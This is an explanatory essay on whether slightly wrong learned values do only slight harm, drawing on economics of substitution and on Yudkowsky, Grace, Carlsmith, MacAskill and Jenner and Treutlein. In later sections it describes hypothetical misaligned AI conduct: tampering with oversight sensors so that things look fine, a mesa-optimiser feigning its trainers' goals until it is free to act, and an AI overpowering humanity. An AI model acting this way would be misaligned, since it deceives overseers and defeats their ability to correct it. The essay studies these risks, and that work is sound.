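# Do slightly wrong values do only slight harm? Additivity, complementarity and the dispute over value fragility

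## How separate values combine into one measure

The problem of value fragility in AI safety theory concerns a future in which a very capable AI system reshapes the world according to goals that it learned from people and that nearly match human values. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward the fragility thesis, which holds that optimising hard for slightly wrong values yields a future of almost no worth. A tolerance argument is any argument that slightly wrong values yield only slightly worse outcomes. Katja Grace, who studies risks from AI, made one by pointing out that AI-generated faces almost never lack a nose.

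Part of this dispute is about machine learning. Another part has little to do with AI and concerns how the things people care about combine into one judgement of how good an outcome is. Economists and decision theorists have long studied that question, and most of the vocabulary below comes from them.

### Dimensions, a budget and an optimiser

A dimension of value is something that matters in its own right, such as joy, knowledge or novelty. Money is usually not one, since people want it for what it buys. The decision theory text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the example of choosing a flat. If size, location and cost are all that ultimately matter to a tenant, the tenant must be indifferent between two flats that match on all three. Commute time is not a fourth dimension, because a short commute is part of what makes a location good, and listing both would count it twice.

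A utility function takes the level of every dimension of value and returns a single number, higher for better outcomes. More of both joy and knowledge would be best, but limited resources force a choice between them. We can set total resources to 1 and choose units so that a given amount of resources produces the same amount of any dimension. An optimiser picks, from all the outcomes within reach, the one with the highest number on its own utility function, which may not be the right function.

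Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) puts these same parts into a model of an AI system. The state of the world has several attributes, a human's utility rises with each of them, and a constraint limits which states are feasible. A robot changes the world step by step to raise a "proxy" utility that depends on only some of the attributes. In the paper's example, the designers of a system that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four levels may total at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Maximising the true utility would therefore set each level to 5, for a total of 20. The designers, however, put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, since community well-being in particular is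 very hard to measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could trade a little of it away for more of something in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

The even split in the recommender example comes entirely from the constraint. The utility is a plain sum, which gives no extra value to balance, but the constraint squares each attribute, so each further unit of any one attribute uses up more of the limit than the last. A utility function can also value balance directly, and most of the argument about fragility concerns that case.

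### Adding, replacing and needing

Value is additively separable when the total is a sum of terms that each depend on only one dimension. For example, a tenant might give each flat separate points for size, location and low rent, then add them up. A better location then adds as many points to a large flat as to a small one. Separability describes the tenant's preferences, so it can hold even though flats in good locations tend to have high rents.

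Many pairs of things fail the test. Complements are each worth more when the other is present, and substitutes can replace one another. The extremes are perfect substitutes, such as two identical brands of bottled water, where only the total counts, and perfect complements, such as left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless without right ones.

An essential dimension is one whose complete absence brings the total value to zero, whatever the others are. In a restaurant, a better kitchen can make up for having one or two fewer cooks, but not for having none. Cooks are therefore essential without being perfect complements to the kitchen. The two properties are easy to confuse because some goods, such as left and right shoes, have both.

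The elasticity of substitution measures how much people shift their mix of two things when the relative price changes. It runs from zero for perfect complements to infinity for perfect substitutes. An elasticity of 2 means that if one thing becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, its quantity relative to the other falls by about 2%.

An exercise in Rutherford's *Lecture Notes on Constant Elasticity Functions* (2002) shows how to get such a number from behaviour. Mikki spends 30% of her income in Boulder on rent, 10% on food and 60% on skiing. She moves to Georgetown, where rent and food cost the same but skiing costs ten times as much, and spends only 30% on skiing. If her spending on rent and food keeps its old proportions, food now takes 17.5%. The amount she skis relative to the amount of food she buys has therefore fallen by a factor of 35 in response to a tenfold price rise. Since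 35 is 10 to the power 1.54, her elasticity is about 1.54. She gives up skiing more readily than someone who keeps spending the same share on it, whose elasticity would be exactly 1.

### A family of rules for combining values

Mikki's case assumes that the elasticity is the same at every mix of goods and for every pair. The utility functions with this property form the constant-elasticity family, a standard tool in economics. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights of three dimensions, adding up to 1. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the resources that go to each, and let s be the elasticity of substitution. With r = (s − 1)/s, the utility is

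U = (w₁(x₁/w₁)^r + w₂(x₂/w₂)^r + w₃(x₃/w₃)^r)^(1/r)

Each ratio x/w compares what a dimension receives with its weight. The formula is a kind of average of these ratios. The lower s is, the more the lowest ratio lowers the average.

If joy has weight 0.5, knowledge 0.3 and novelty 0.2, an optimiser with the right values gives each dimension a share of resources equal to its weight and reaches U = 1, whatever the elasticity s, provided s is finite and above zero. The gain from putting slightly more into a dimension depends only on its ratio x/w of resources to weight, and shrinks as that ratio rises. Moving resources from a dimension with a high ratio to one with a low ratio therefore always raises U, until all the ratios are equal. Since the resources and the weights each add up to 1, every ratio must then be 1.

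This result depends on how one writes the function. In the usual textbook version, the coefficients are not spending shares. Coefficients of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with an elasticity of 2 would send roughly two thirds of the budget to joy and a tenth to novelty. Rutherford recommends the version above, which he calls the calibrated share form, because its weights are the budget shares at a reference point. It is also better for comparing values, because a weight of 0.3 means the same thing at every elasticity.

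Particular values of s give familiar rules:

| Elasticity s | Rule for combining | Is every dimension essential? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The minimum: the lowest of x₁/w₁, x₂/w₂, x₃/w₃ | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1/(w₁²/x₁ + w₂²/x₂ + w₃²/x₃) | Yes |
| 1 | The product of powers: (x₁/w₁)^w₁ × (x₂/w₂)^w₂ × (x₃/w₃)^w₃ | Yes |
| 2 | (√(w₁x₁) + √(w₂x₂) + √(w₃x₃))² | No |
| Infinite | The plain sum: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | No |

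At an elasticity of 1 or below, a future with no novelty has zero value, however much joy and knowledge it contains. Above 1, such a future keeps some value. The plain sum is unusual in this family because the weights cancel out, so every way of dividing the budget is equally good, whether it follows the weights or puts everything into joy.

Whether value is additive depends on the scale used to report it, but the elasticity of substitution does not. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so someone who values joy multiplied by knowledge ranks all outcomes exactly as someone who values log joy plus log knowledge, and the second function is additively separable. A suitable power in place of the logarithm gives the same result for every other member of the constant-elasticity family except the minimum. A sum of separate terms can therefore still have essential dimensions,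 because log joy falls without limit as joy approaches zero and no amount of knowledge makes up for that.

### Three ways for learned values to be wrong

Suppose the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are right and the true elasticity is 0.5. An AI system that learns these values can go wrong in at least three ways.

In a weight error, the learned values include every dimension but weight each one somewhat wrongly. The system might learn weights of 0.45 for joy, 0.33 for knowledge and 0.22 for novelty.

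An omission leaves out a dimension. A system that never learned to value novelty would have weights of 0.625 for joy and 0.375 for knowledge, which keep their true proportions to each other. The recommender that ignores community well-being makes this error, as does King Midas, the opening example in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. He wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, without accounting for food, and starved.

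In a combination error, the dimensions and the weights are right but the rule that joins them is wrong. The system might treat joy, knowledge and novelty as substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, when they are complements.

It isn't obvious which of these errors count as "slight." An omission is a weight error in which the weight has shrunk to zero. If human values have a hundred dimensions, a system that lacks one of them still has 99% of the list, so its error is tiny by that count. By the same count, a system with all hundred weights a little off has an error in every entry.

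### Measuring the loss in resources

"Slightly worse" also needs a measure, and the percentage of value lost does not work because it depends on the scale. Suppose the right optimiser reaches U = 1 and an optimiser with wrong values reaches 0.9, a loss of 10%. The square of U ranks every outcome in the same order as U does, but on that scale the loss is 19%. If 100 is added to U instead, the loss is 0.1%. Choices between gambles rule out some scales, since maximising the average of U does not always lead to the same choices as maximising the average of its square. But the zero point stays arbitrary, because adding 100 to U changes no choice.

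Measuring the loss as a share of resources avoids this problem. The resource-equivalent loss is the share of all resources one would give up to have the right values in charge instead of the wrong ones. In the example, the right optimiser needs only 0.9 of the budget to do as well as the wrong optimiser does with all of it, so the loss is 10%. Squaring U or adding 100 to it leaves the loss at 10%, because the same operation applies to both outcomes.

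The idea of a resource-equivalent loss goes back at least to Debreu, who looked for a numerical measure of the "dead loss" in an economy that falls short of its best in *The Coefficient of Resource Utilization* (1951). Debreu's coefficient is the smallest fraction of the available resources that could have left everyone as well off as they actually are. The resource-equivalent loss is one minus that fraction, with a single set of right values in place of Debreu's many consumers.

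In the constant-elasticity family, doubling the spending on every dimension doubles U, so a given percentage change in U is worth the same percentage change in income, as Rutherford points out. The resource-equivalent loss is therefore 1 − U. Mikki's U is about 0.36 in Georgetown and 1 in Boulder, so she would have been as well off staying in Boulder on 36% of her income. Expensive skiing has cost her the equivalent of the other 64%.

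The choice of scale can greatly change how large a loss looks. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it is to reach a nearly ideal future, treats the value of the future as a product of many factors, so that very good futures are rare even among those that do well on average. If each of ten factors is at 0.9 of its best level, their product is 0.35, which looks like a loss of 65%. The tenth root of that product ranks futures identically, but it is 0.9, which looks like a loss of 10%. If each factor grows in proportion to the resources devoted to it, the right optimiser could match this future with 10% fewer resources.

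That does not make the 0.35 a mistake. The resource-equivalent loss measures what the wrong values waste, in a unit that both sides of the dispute can use. But it does not cover choices between gambles. Someone who takes the plain product as the true scale for gambles would give up this future for a 36% chance of a perfect one and a 64% chance of a worthless one. The measure can also mislead if value levels off once there is enough of everything, because giving up half of a very large budget may then be no great sacrifice.

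The claim that slightly wrong values do only slight harm might rest on any of several assumptions: that value is additively separable, that its dimensions substitute for one another easily enough that none is essential, that the learned values include every dimension, or that they combine the dimensions by the right rule. Which of these does the claim need?

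## The argument that one missing value can ruin the rest

The best-known argument for the fragility thesis, made in Yudkowsky's blog essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), is about leaving out a value. The essay concludes that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" will contain almost nothing of worth. Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people judge and revise their morals. Yudkowsky says a full defence would have to go back through 75% of his earlier posts, so the essay relies mainly on a few thought experiments.

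### Minds that lack one thing

Each thought experiment describes a powerful mind with all human values but one. A mind without boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third values everything except subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries that no one is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible.

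From these cases Yudkowsky concludes that human value has at least two essential dimensions, each of which would make the future worthless if it alone were lost. He adds, "Not every single blow will shatter all value", so human value may also have many dimensions that are not essential.

The conclusion follows only if the mind produces none of the thing it fails to value and everything else is worth little without that thing.

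Yudkowsky argues that an agent that doesn't value something won't produce it, because valuable things appear only when some goal system acts to create them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which everything missing from the proxy falls to its minimum, is a formal version of the same idea. In a companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky argues that this holds even for boredom, although any intelligent agent has a reason to try new things in case they work better. He imagines an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it puts a lot of effort into searching for better methods, but it searches less as the improvements get smaller, and it ends up using the best method it knows over and over. Unlike the paperclip maker, people now want a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake, though evolution may have given them boredom to make them explore.

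The other step is the claim that joy and novelty are complements. The replayed experience may contain more joy than any human life so far, and someone who scored joy and novelty separately and added the scores would call that future a great success with one gap. Yudkowsky expects readers to find it dull and pointless, and they will do so only if joy is worth little to them without novelty. The evidence that a dimension is essential is therefore the reader's reaction.

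Not everyone reacts that way. Joe Carlsmith reports in *An even deeper atheism* that various friends endorse a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of ideal lives inside a machine. One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to turn civilisation into pure pleasure once its other duties were done. Another pointed out that many people never tire of bowling. For them, joy may substitute almost perfectly for novelty, and a future of replayed experience may lose little value. Fewer people would accept a future without consciousness, although Carlsmith knows some who care much less about it than Yudkowsky does.

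A mind can also have something called boredom and still make this error. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* describes hypothetical aliens who count fewer things as the same than we do, so a video game seems new to them whenever its pixels change shade. By human standards, they would play the same game forever. They value a kind of novelty, but not the kind people care about, so the effect is the same as if the value were missing.

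### The telephone number

*Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), a statement of views from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, claims that a goal system that is 90% right does not deliver 90% of the value. In the most famous illustration of the thesis, it compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's phone number correctly, which does not reach someone who is 90% similar to him.

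The comparison with telephone numbers works because every digit matters and each is either right or wrong, so dialling 6 instead of 7 is no better than dialling 2. The numbers next to Yudkowsky's also belong to unrelated people. Map coordinates behave differently. An error in the last digit of a precise latitude puts a visitor a few steps from the right door, while an error in the first digit may put them in another country. The comparison assumes that human values are more like a telephone number than a latitude, which is the point in dispute.

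The telephone number comparison also assumes more than complementarity. Someone with ten left shoes and nine right shoes still has nine pairs, so even perfect complements lose only a tenth of their value when one of them falls short by a tenth. The comparison is harsher than Yudkowsky's essay too, since every digit of a telephone number is essential but not every human value is. According to Issawiki's *One wrong number problem*, a page that collects Yudkowsky's uses of the image, he has also applied it to sudden jumps in technological progress. The image describes any all-or-nothing relationship and is not evidence that value is one.

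MIRI's own example differs from the one in the 2009 essay because it gives a value far too little weight rather than leaving it out. MIRI imagines aliens who share almost all human values but are much less prone to boredom. They might spend most of their computing power on a single peak experience, repeated with slightly different pixel colours. The example includes no figure for how weak their boredom must be before most of the value disappears.

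### An AI that is nice 95% of the time

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that alignment, the match between an AI's goals and what people want, does not vary along a single scale. In their view, an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, and it may not give humanity a respectable share of the future.

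Good behaviour can come from many different motives. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with drives that resemble curiosity and a wish to conserve nature, which observers might take as a sign of humane values. Once it was far more capable, it might pursue its curiosity without being conscious and keep a version of humanity edited to suit its tastes. They point out that people might do something similar to nature by removing mosquitoes that kill children.

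The other problem remains even if the values are almost exactly right. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would steer towards a future in which the same "best" day repeats forever if it had every human value except a preference for novelty.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that they don't consider this outcome plausible, because engineers skilled enough to give a superintelligence every good value except novelty could almost surely keep it from acting until they had finished. The example is therefore a poor guide to what real AI systems will do wrong, and they expect much stranger goals. It is still useful as a test of how values combine. Most of the page is about a different case, an AI that cares about people only a little.

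### Value as a product

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill reach a similar view without assuming that an AI is in charge. Their August 2025 essay *No Easy Eutopia* is the source of the product model, in which ten factors at 0.9 multiply to only 0.35. Nine perfect factors and one at zero also average 0.9, but their product is zero. If the flawed factor is at 0.9 instead, the product is 0.9, so a single slight flaw does only slight harm. In this model, slight flaws do great harm only when there are many of them.

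Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. If value is the product of ten factors and the best future scores 1 on each, a future with equal scores on all ten needs at least about 0.93 on each to be mostly great.

To show how rare good futures could be, they draw each factor at random from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. Each factor averages 0.5, so each one added halves the expected product. With five factors it is about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. These figures assume the factors are independent. If all five always had the same level, perhaps because the same institutions shaped them, the expected product would be about 0.17.

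Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons to think value works like this. Total utilitarianism says the best future has the largest sum of wellbeing. That sum is the number of beings times their average wellbeing, so an enormous future full of the wrong kind of being is worth almost nothing. Views that give less weight to scale might treat happiness, autonomy and diversity as complements. Happy and free clones would lack diversity, and a varied population of happy, engineered drones would lack autonomy.

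They also offer two analogies. A few people are far wealthier than the rest, as one would expect if wealth were the product of many factors. And someone whose life goes well in every respect except for chronic pain or severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to the median person than to the happiest people.

The wealth analogy illustrates a product of factors but is little evidence that the value of a future works that way. The example of chronic pain is more relevant, but a plain sum with a large negative term for pain would give the same result. The example also doesn't show that any dimension is essential, since a life with chronic pain is far from worthless.

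Intuitions about gambles offer one way to test the product model. Moorhouse and MacAskill count one future as twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the better one and extinction is exactly as good as getting the other for certain. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, their summary of the essay, applies this to a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people. Their intuition strongly favours having that utopia for certain over a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction, but they conclude that the intuition is mistaken. A reader who trusts it should value the common-sense utopia at more than a tenth of the best future, and should doubt any list of factors whose product is lower.

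In *Better Futures* (2025), the series that includes the essay, MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80% but expects a surviving humanity to reach less than 10% of the best feasible value. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, making survival certain would add 2% of the best future's value, while perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would add 72%.

One commenter on the summary objected that extreme fragility undermines this case for improving the future. If value is the product of very many factors, most of them will still be wrong after any intervention. Raising a future from a ten-billionth to a billionth of the best is a tenfold gain, but it still leaves an almost total failure. The commenter argued that protecting worlds already on course for the best outcome would do more good. One of the authors replied that the objection is right for 100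 factors but perhaps not for five. In the random model, perfecting one factor always doubles the expected value. With five factors it rises from 1/32 to 1/16, but with 100 the doubled value is still far below a billionth of a billionth.

Another commenter suggested valuing a world at its average wellbeing times a function of its population that levels off as the population grows. This is also a product, but halving a huge population would lower the world's value only slightly. In reply, the author traced the idea to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng and objected that it probably makes near-term extinction look good, because it limits the value of good futures but not the badness of terrible ones.

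### Fragility without complements

*No Easy Eutopia* also argues for fragility without relying on complements. On what Moorhouse and MacAskill call linear views, each region of space adds its value independently of the others. Some arrangement of matter and energy produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. If the best arrangements are far better than ordinary ones, a future made up of ordinary ones achieves only a small fraction of what it could. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey as a hint that the gap is this large. More than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

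This argument adds up value across places, not across dimensions of value, so joy and novelty could still be complements within each place. It also conflicts with Yudkowsky's example of boredom, because the best future on a linear view is a single arrangement repeated across the universe, which is what the mind without boredom produces. The two are compatible only if the arrangement is large enough to contain a varied civilisation, and Moorhouse and MacAskill allow for anything from the size of a sugar cube to the size of a planet.

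### Whether every small error is fatal

None of these arguments implies that every small error destroys the future. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. He says that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value, but that humans might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these few. He calls making such a list "a fool's errand" because human nature is so complicated, but the list allows for many differences that are not fatal.

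MIRI likewise describes making a good AI as passing a threshold rather than improving the AI by 10% at a time. Such an AI might work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, instead of following a list of good ideas. MIRI suggests that two projects that both built such an AI correctly might get about equally good results, even if one project's researchers were 20% kinder. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no one needs to identify every human desire and give it a weight, though they think current training methods can't reliably produce an AI that does what people mean.

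Yudkowsky has sometimes made a broader claim. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if one starts with an exact 1000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and begins to mutate it, the value an AI creates from it "falls off rapidly". This claim covers small changes in almost any direction, whereas the 2009 examples involve quite specific kinds of difference, as Carlsmith notes, crediting Grace.

The closest thing Carlsmith has found to a formal argument for the broader claim is a variant of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. Two slightly different utility functions may assign similar values to the outcomes people usually meet, but a very powerful optimiser searches a far larger space of outcomes, where the values may no longer match at all. The outcome it chose would then be no better, by the right values, than one picked at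 random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing. Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight, because it leaves open when and why the two functions would stop matching.

Carlsmith also points out that the argument applies to people as well as AI. It implies that two people who both want to maximise pleasure, but differ slightly about which pleasure is best, would each find the other's ideal future almost worthless. Yudkowsky does not hold this view about people, and Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would do far better with the future than a paperclip maker. If small differences between people are not fatal, anyone making the broader claim has to explain why equally small differences between people and an AI would be.

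## The argument that slightly wrong values do slight harm

One reply to the fragility thesis starts from the fact that people already differ in their values. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists gaps in the standard argument that advanced AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk"). One step of that argument is that a very capable AI would probably want a future about as bad as an empty universe, partly because value is fragile.

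Three of Grace's replies to this step concern how close an AI's values must be to human ones. First, she argues that many different sets of values are acceptable, so an AI does not need exactly the right set. Second, an AI trained on human examples may end up very close to human values. Third, Yudkowsky's examples involve losing a value completely, so we can learn little from them about getting a value slightly wrong. Grace guesses that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

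### A region of acceptable values

Grace suspects that people would still disagree somewhat about what they value even if they could think about it for as long as they liked. If so, "human values" is a region containing many different people's values, rather than a single point that an AI has to hit. A future run by an AI with values inside that region should be no worse, on average, than one run by some human other than you.

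The values one person reaches after long reflection may also depend on accidents, perhaps on which arguments they heard first. An AI whose values differ slightly from yours might then have the values you would have reached if you had heard the arguments in another order.

Grace also describes a larger region of values whose holders behave acceptably because of incentives. Even very bad people, she argues, rarely do anything too objectionable, because it isn't in their interest. She expects this region to be smaller for more capable beings such as advanced AIs, but not empty. She concludes that proving perfect alignment impossible would not prove that AI leads to disaster, because that depends on how close is close enough, which nobody knows.

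The region may be much narrower in some directions than in others. In a footnote, Grace allows that the tolerance could be zero along some dimensions, so that any error there would be catastrophic. This concession matters more than its place in a footnote suggests, because human disagreement shows only how much people vary, and in some respects they hardly vary at all. Two friends may weigh joy against knowledge quite differently, while almost everyone gives some weight to whether anyone is conscious. So the range of tolerable human views about joy is no evidence that an AI could safely be wrong about consciousness.

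The argument also compares the AI with other people rather than with the best possible future. Grace points out that an AI with someone else's values could still be a huge loss to you, provided that your ideal future is vastly better, by your values, than the one another person would choose, and that you had expected to get a small share of the future, which the AI now takes away.

Suppose that value adds up across resources and you expected to control 1% of them. If you think other people's use of resources is worth a thousandth as much as your own, losing your share to an AI with typical human values destroys about 91% of the value you expected. If you think their use is worth half as much as yours, you lose only about 1%. Grace doubts that these conditions hold, and says that anyone for whom they hold should worry about more general problems than AI.

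A commenter on the essay raised a related problem. An AI's values could fall within the human range but close to those of its builders, and the AI could then ignore what much of humanity wants.

### Would people ruin the future for one another?

The argument for fragility applies to people as well as AI, so Carlsmith considers how someone might accept it and still trust other people.

The usual way is to expect people to converge, meaning that enough reflection would bring them to nearly the same values. For example, Yudkowsky and Carlsmith's friends who endorse endless bliss might come to agree about boredom. Carlsmith calls this a strong, convenient and so far undefended hypothesis. Unlike AIs, people share genes, bodies, a kind of brain and a human upbringing, but nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to make their values converge.

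One reason to doubt the argument comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes. He argues that moral systems agree about everyday cases because people built them to fit those cases. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all think we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, though, utilitarianism might lead to filling the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality to spending all our time singing praise inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone. Even classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care above all about preventing suffering, think in similar ways, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would prefer that nothing existed.

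Many human wants are also partial, in that Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally. One reply is that such wants are easy to satisfy, so more impartial values would determine what happens to most of the universe. Carlsmith answers that if this solves the problem between people, developers might be able to give AIs easily satisfied values too.

Some explanations of why an AI's goals would go wrong seem to apply to people as well. Soares expects the first AI minds to be a tangle of badly connected parts, whose final goals depend on the details of how they sort out their contradictions. Yudkowsky argues that the world corrects false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions, but does not correct goals in the same way. Human minds are also tangles, and the world does not correct human goals any better. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that you should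 trust nobody else with the future, or even yourself next year, because a book or a love affair might change your values a little. Carlsmith does not endorse that conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky, but thinks the assumptions lead towards it unless one of them is changed.

Defenders of the fragility thesis face a dilemma. If small differences in values almost always make the future worthless under hard optimisation, a future controlled by almost any other human would be worthless too, and keeping AI under human control would not prevent this. If small differences are often harmless, an AI with slightly wrong values might be harmless too, and the thesis gives no reason to expect otherwise.

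Someone who accepts that other people's ideal futures are worthless can respond by trying to stop anyone, human or AI, from controlling everything. People have never had identical values, and Carlsmith observes that they live together partly because checks and balances keep their neighbours from becoming dictators. On this view, the alignment problem is largely about the balance of power. This offers little reassurance if AI destroys that balance, and many competing AIs would not be much better than one in control if none of them valued anything good.

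One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that the reasoning proves too much. If sharing the world with more beings whose values differ from ours were bad, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, yet a world of 8 billion people seems better to live in than one of 800 million. This is a fair objection to a general fear of beings with different values, but it does not remove the dilemma, because none of the 8 billion gets to arrange the universe alone.

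AI Impacts, the research project that published Grace's essay, lists the danger from other people as a separate argument for AI risk. People who broadly agree about the present world might, if they had much more power, choose futures that others find catastrophic, and AI may give some of them that power. One objection it lists is that the argument applies to anything that empowers people, so it does not show that AI is unusually dangerous.

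The alternative is to accept that the differences between people's values are mostly harmless and argue that an AI's errors would be larger or of a different kind. Whether they would be depends on how AI systems learn values.

### How far learned values are from human ones

Grace uses d for the distance between the values trainers intend and the values an AI learns. If d does not have to be zero, it only has to be small enough, and she knows of two things that could make it too large.

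Training uses a finite number of examples, so the learned values never fit the intended ones exactly, though more data reduces this error. A more serious problem is that training might produce a "misaligned mesa-optimiser", a system with a goal of its own that understands its situation and pretends to share its trainers' goal until it is free to act. Its real goal could be almost anything, and Grace accepts that d would then probably be unacceptably large.

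If trainers avoid creating such a system, Grace finds it plausible that d is very small. People seem to learn much of their values from examples, so the differences between people may come from a process similar to machine training and be similar in size to d. Developers who wanted machine learning to be more accurate than human learning could probably manage it. She also does not know how to describe a utility function that is close enough to a human one to result from a lot of training but would still be disastrous.

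The comparison with human learning is weaker than it looks. Children have very similar brains, so they tend to draw the same lesson from the same examples. An AI may draw a different lesson that fits those examples just as well.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that errors in an AI's values are harmless if they are small in every state of the world. Let U(s) be the true value of a state s, and let V(s) be the value that the AI has learned to give it. If U and V never differ by more than a small amount ε, the loss from optimising for V instead of U is at most proportional to ε.

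The proof is short. Call the truly best state A and the state the AI chooses B. The true value of B is at least V(B) − ε. V(B) is at least V(A), since the AI preferred B. V(A) is at least U(A) − ε. Putting these together,

U(B) ≥ U(A) − 2ε

If the best state is worth 1 and the learned values are never off by more than 0.01, the AI's choice is worth at least 0.98.

The result holds whether the dimensions of value are complements, substitutes or separate terms in a sum, because it depends only on total value. However, it requires V to be nearly right about every state the AI could bring about, including states no human has ever seen.

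Jenner and Treutlein expect a different error, in which the learned values are almost perfect in situations that people understand and completely wrong in some others. They borrow an example in which an AI tampers with all the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. Suppose developers train the AI on people's ratings of outcomes. People who see only the sensor readings would rate the tampering highly, and the AI would learn to value it, even if its values were right about nearly every ordinary situation.

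More data of the same kind does not fix this. Jenner and Treutlein argue that even an AI that had learned perfectly what people would say about any two outcomes would not be safe, because it would aim at what looks good to people rather than what they would call good if they knew more and had longer to think. The AI might even know that it was not doing what people wanted, and continue anyway.

One of Grace's own candidates for a disastrous error has the same structure. She imagines an AI that sees how little people do to change the world, infers that they want it kept much as it is, and crushes any attempt to improve things. More records of people doing nothing would strengthen the mistake. So one part of d shrinks as data accumulates, but the part that comes from what the data leaves out or gets wrong does not.

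The distinction also suggests a way out of the dilemma about human values. Jenner and Treutlein think the differences between people are closer to the harmless kind, since everyone would presumably dislike the sensor tampering if they knew about it. That is plausible for sensor tampering, but less so for other cases. Someone who cares about novelty and someone who would gladly replay one perfect experience forever may agree about almost every choice in ordinary life. But they disagree completely about the endless replay, which is the state an optimiser with the second person's values would choose.

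Jenner and Treutlein say that Grace gives no real argument against the concern about mesa-optimisers, which they expect to be a big problem unless developers take specific countermeasures.

The forum reply *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* argues that a superintelligent AI with a goal looks for the outcomes that score highest by its values, and that a strong enough search takes it far from the familiar cases in which those values were good enough. The reply adds that whether the AI could easily overpower humanity therefore matters a great deal, since the world could change most in that case. This is a reason to distrust good behaviour in familiar cases as evidence about unfamiliar ones, but it does not establish that the values will fail there.

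### Losing a value and getting it slightly wrong

In her best-known reply, Grace argues that the examples in *Value is Fragile*, such as the mind without boredom, show that value is "not resilient to having components of it moved to zero". She finds it odd to call this fragility, because it implies little about smaller changes, which are what she expects from an AI trained on a lot of data to imitate something.

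Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose does not look like a typical face. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but the image generators of 2022 almost never did. Similarly, a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. Grace guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion without revising it for deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data. Her critics dispute whether generating a face resembles pursuing a goal, which is a separate question from what the examples prove.

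She had made this point more briefly in 2019, using nostrils as the example instead of the nose. She also objected then that the examples assume an AI that takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct errors in their values faster than their influence grows. Companies and political processes already pursue aims that differ from broad human values, and laws and social pressure restrain them.

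The argument about small changes is easier to assess as a list of steps:

1. Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes one dimension of value completely.
2. Removing a dimension can ruin a future even if slightly changing its importance would not.
3. So the examples do not show that slight errors ruin the future.
4. An AI that learns human values from a lot of data will make only slight errors.
5. An AI that optimises for slightly wrong values brings about a future that is only slightly worse.
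6. So an AI that learns human values from a lot of data will bring about a future only slightly worse than the best.

Steps 1 to 3 only remove a reason to believe the fragility thesis. The positive conclusion in step 6 also needs steps 4 and 5, and Grace is more tentative about step 5. She says there might turn out to be a large region around her own values that is also pretty good.

Step 1 is true of the 2009 essay but not of every later example. MIRI's example of aliens who are much less prone to boredom does involve a weight error, but a very large one, so it does not show what a slight error would do.

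Steps 1 to 3 do not assume that value is additively separable. Step 2 fits most naturally with the view that some dimensions of value are essential, because a face without a nose fails as a face however good the eyes are. If value were a sum of separate scores, a future without novelty would lose only one score, and it would be harder to explain why the examples look so bad.

Step 4 may rest on an unstated assumption about how dimensions combine, depending on what "slight" means. If the right weight for novelty is 0.01 and the AI gives it zero, the omission can look slight. But calling it slight because it would do little harm assumes that novelty is not essential.

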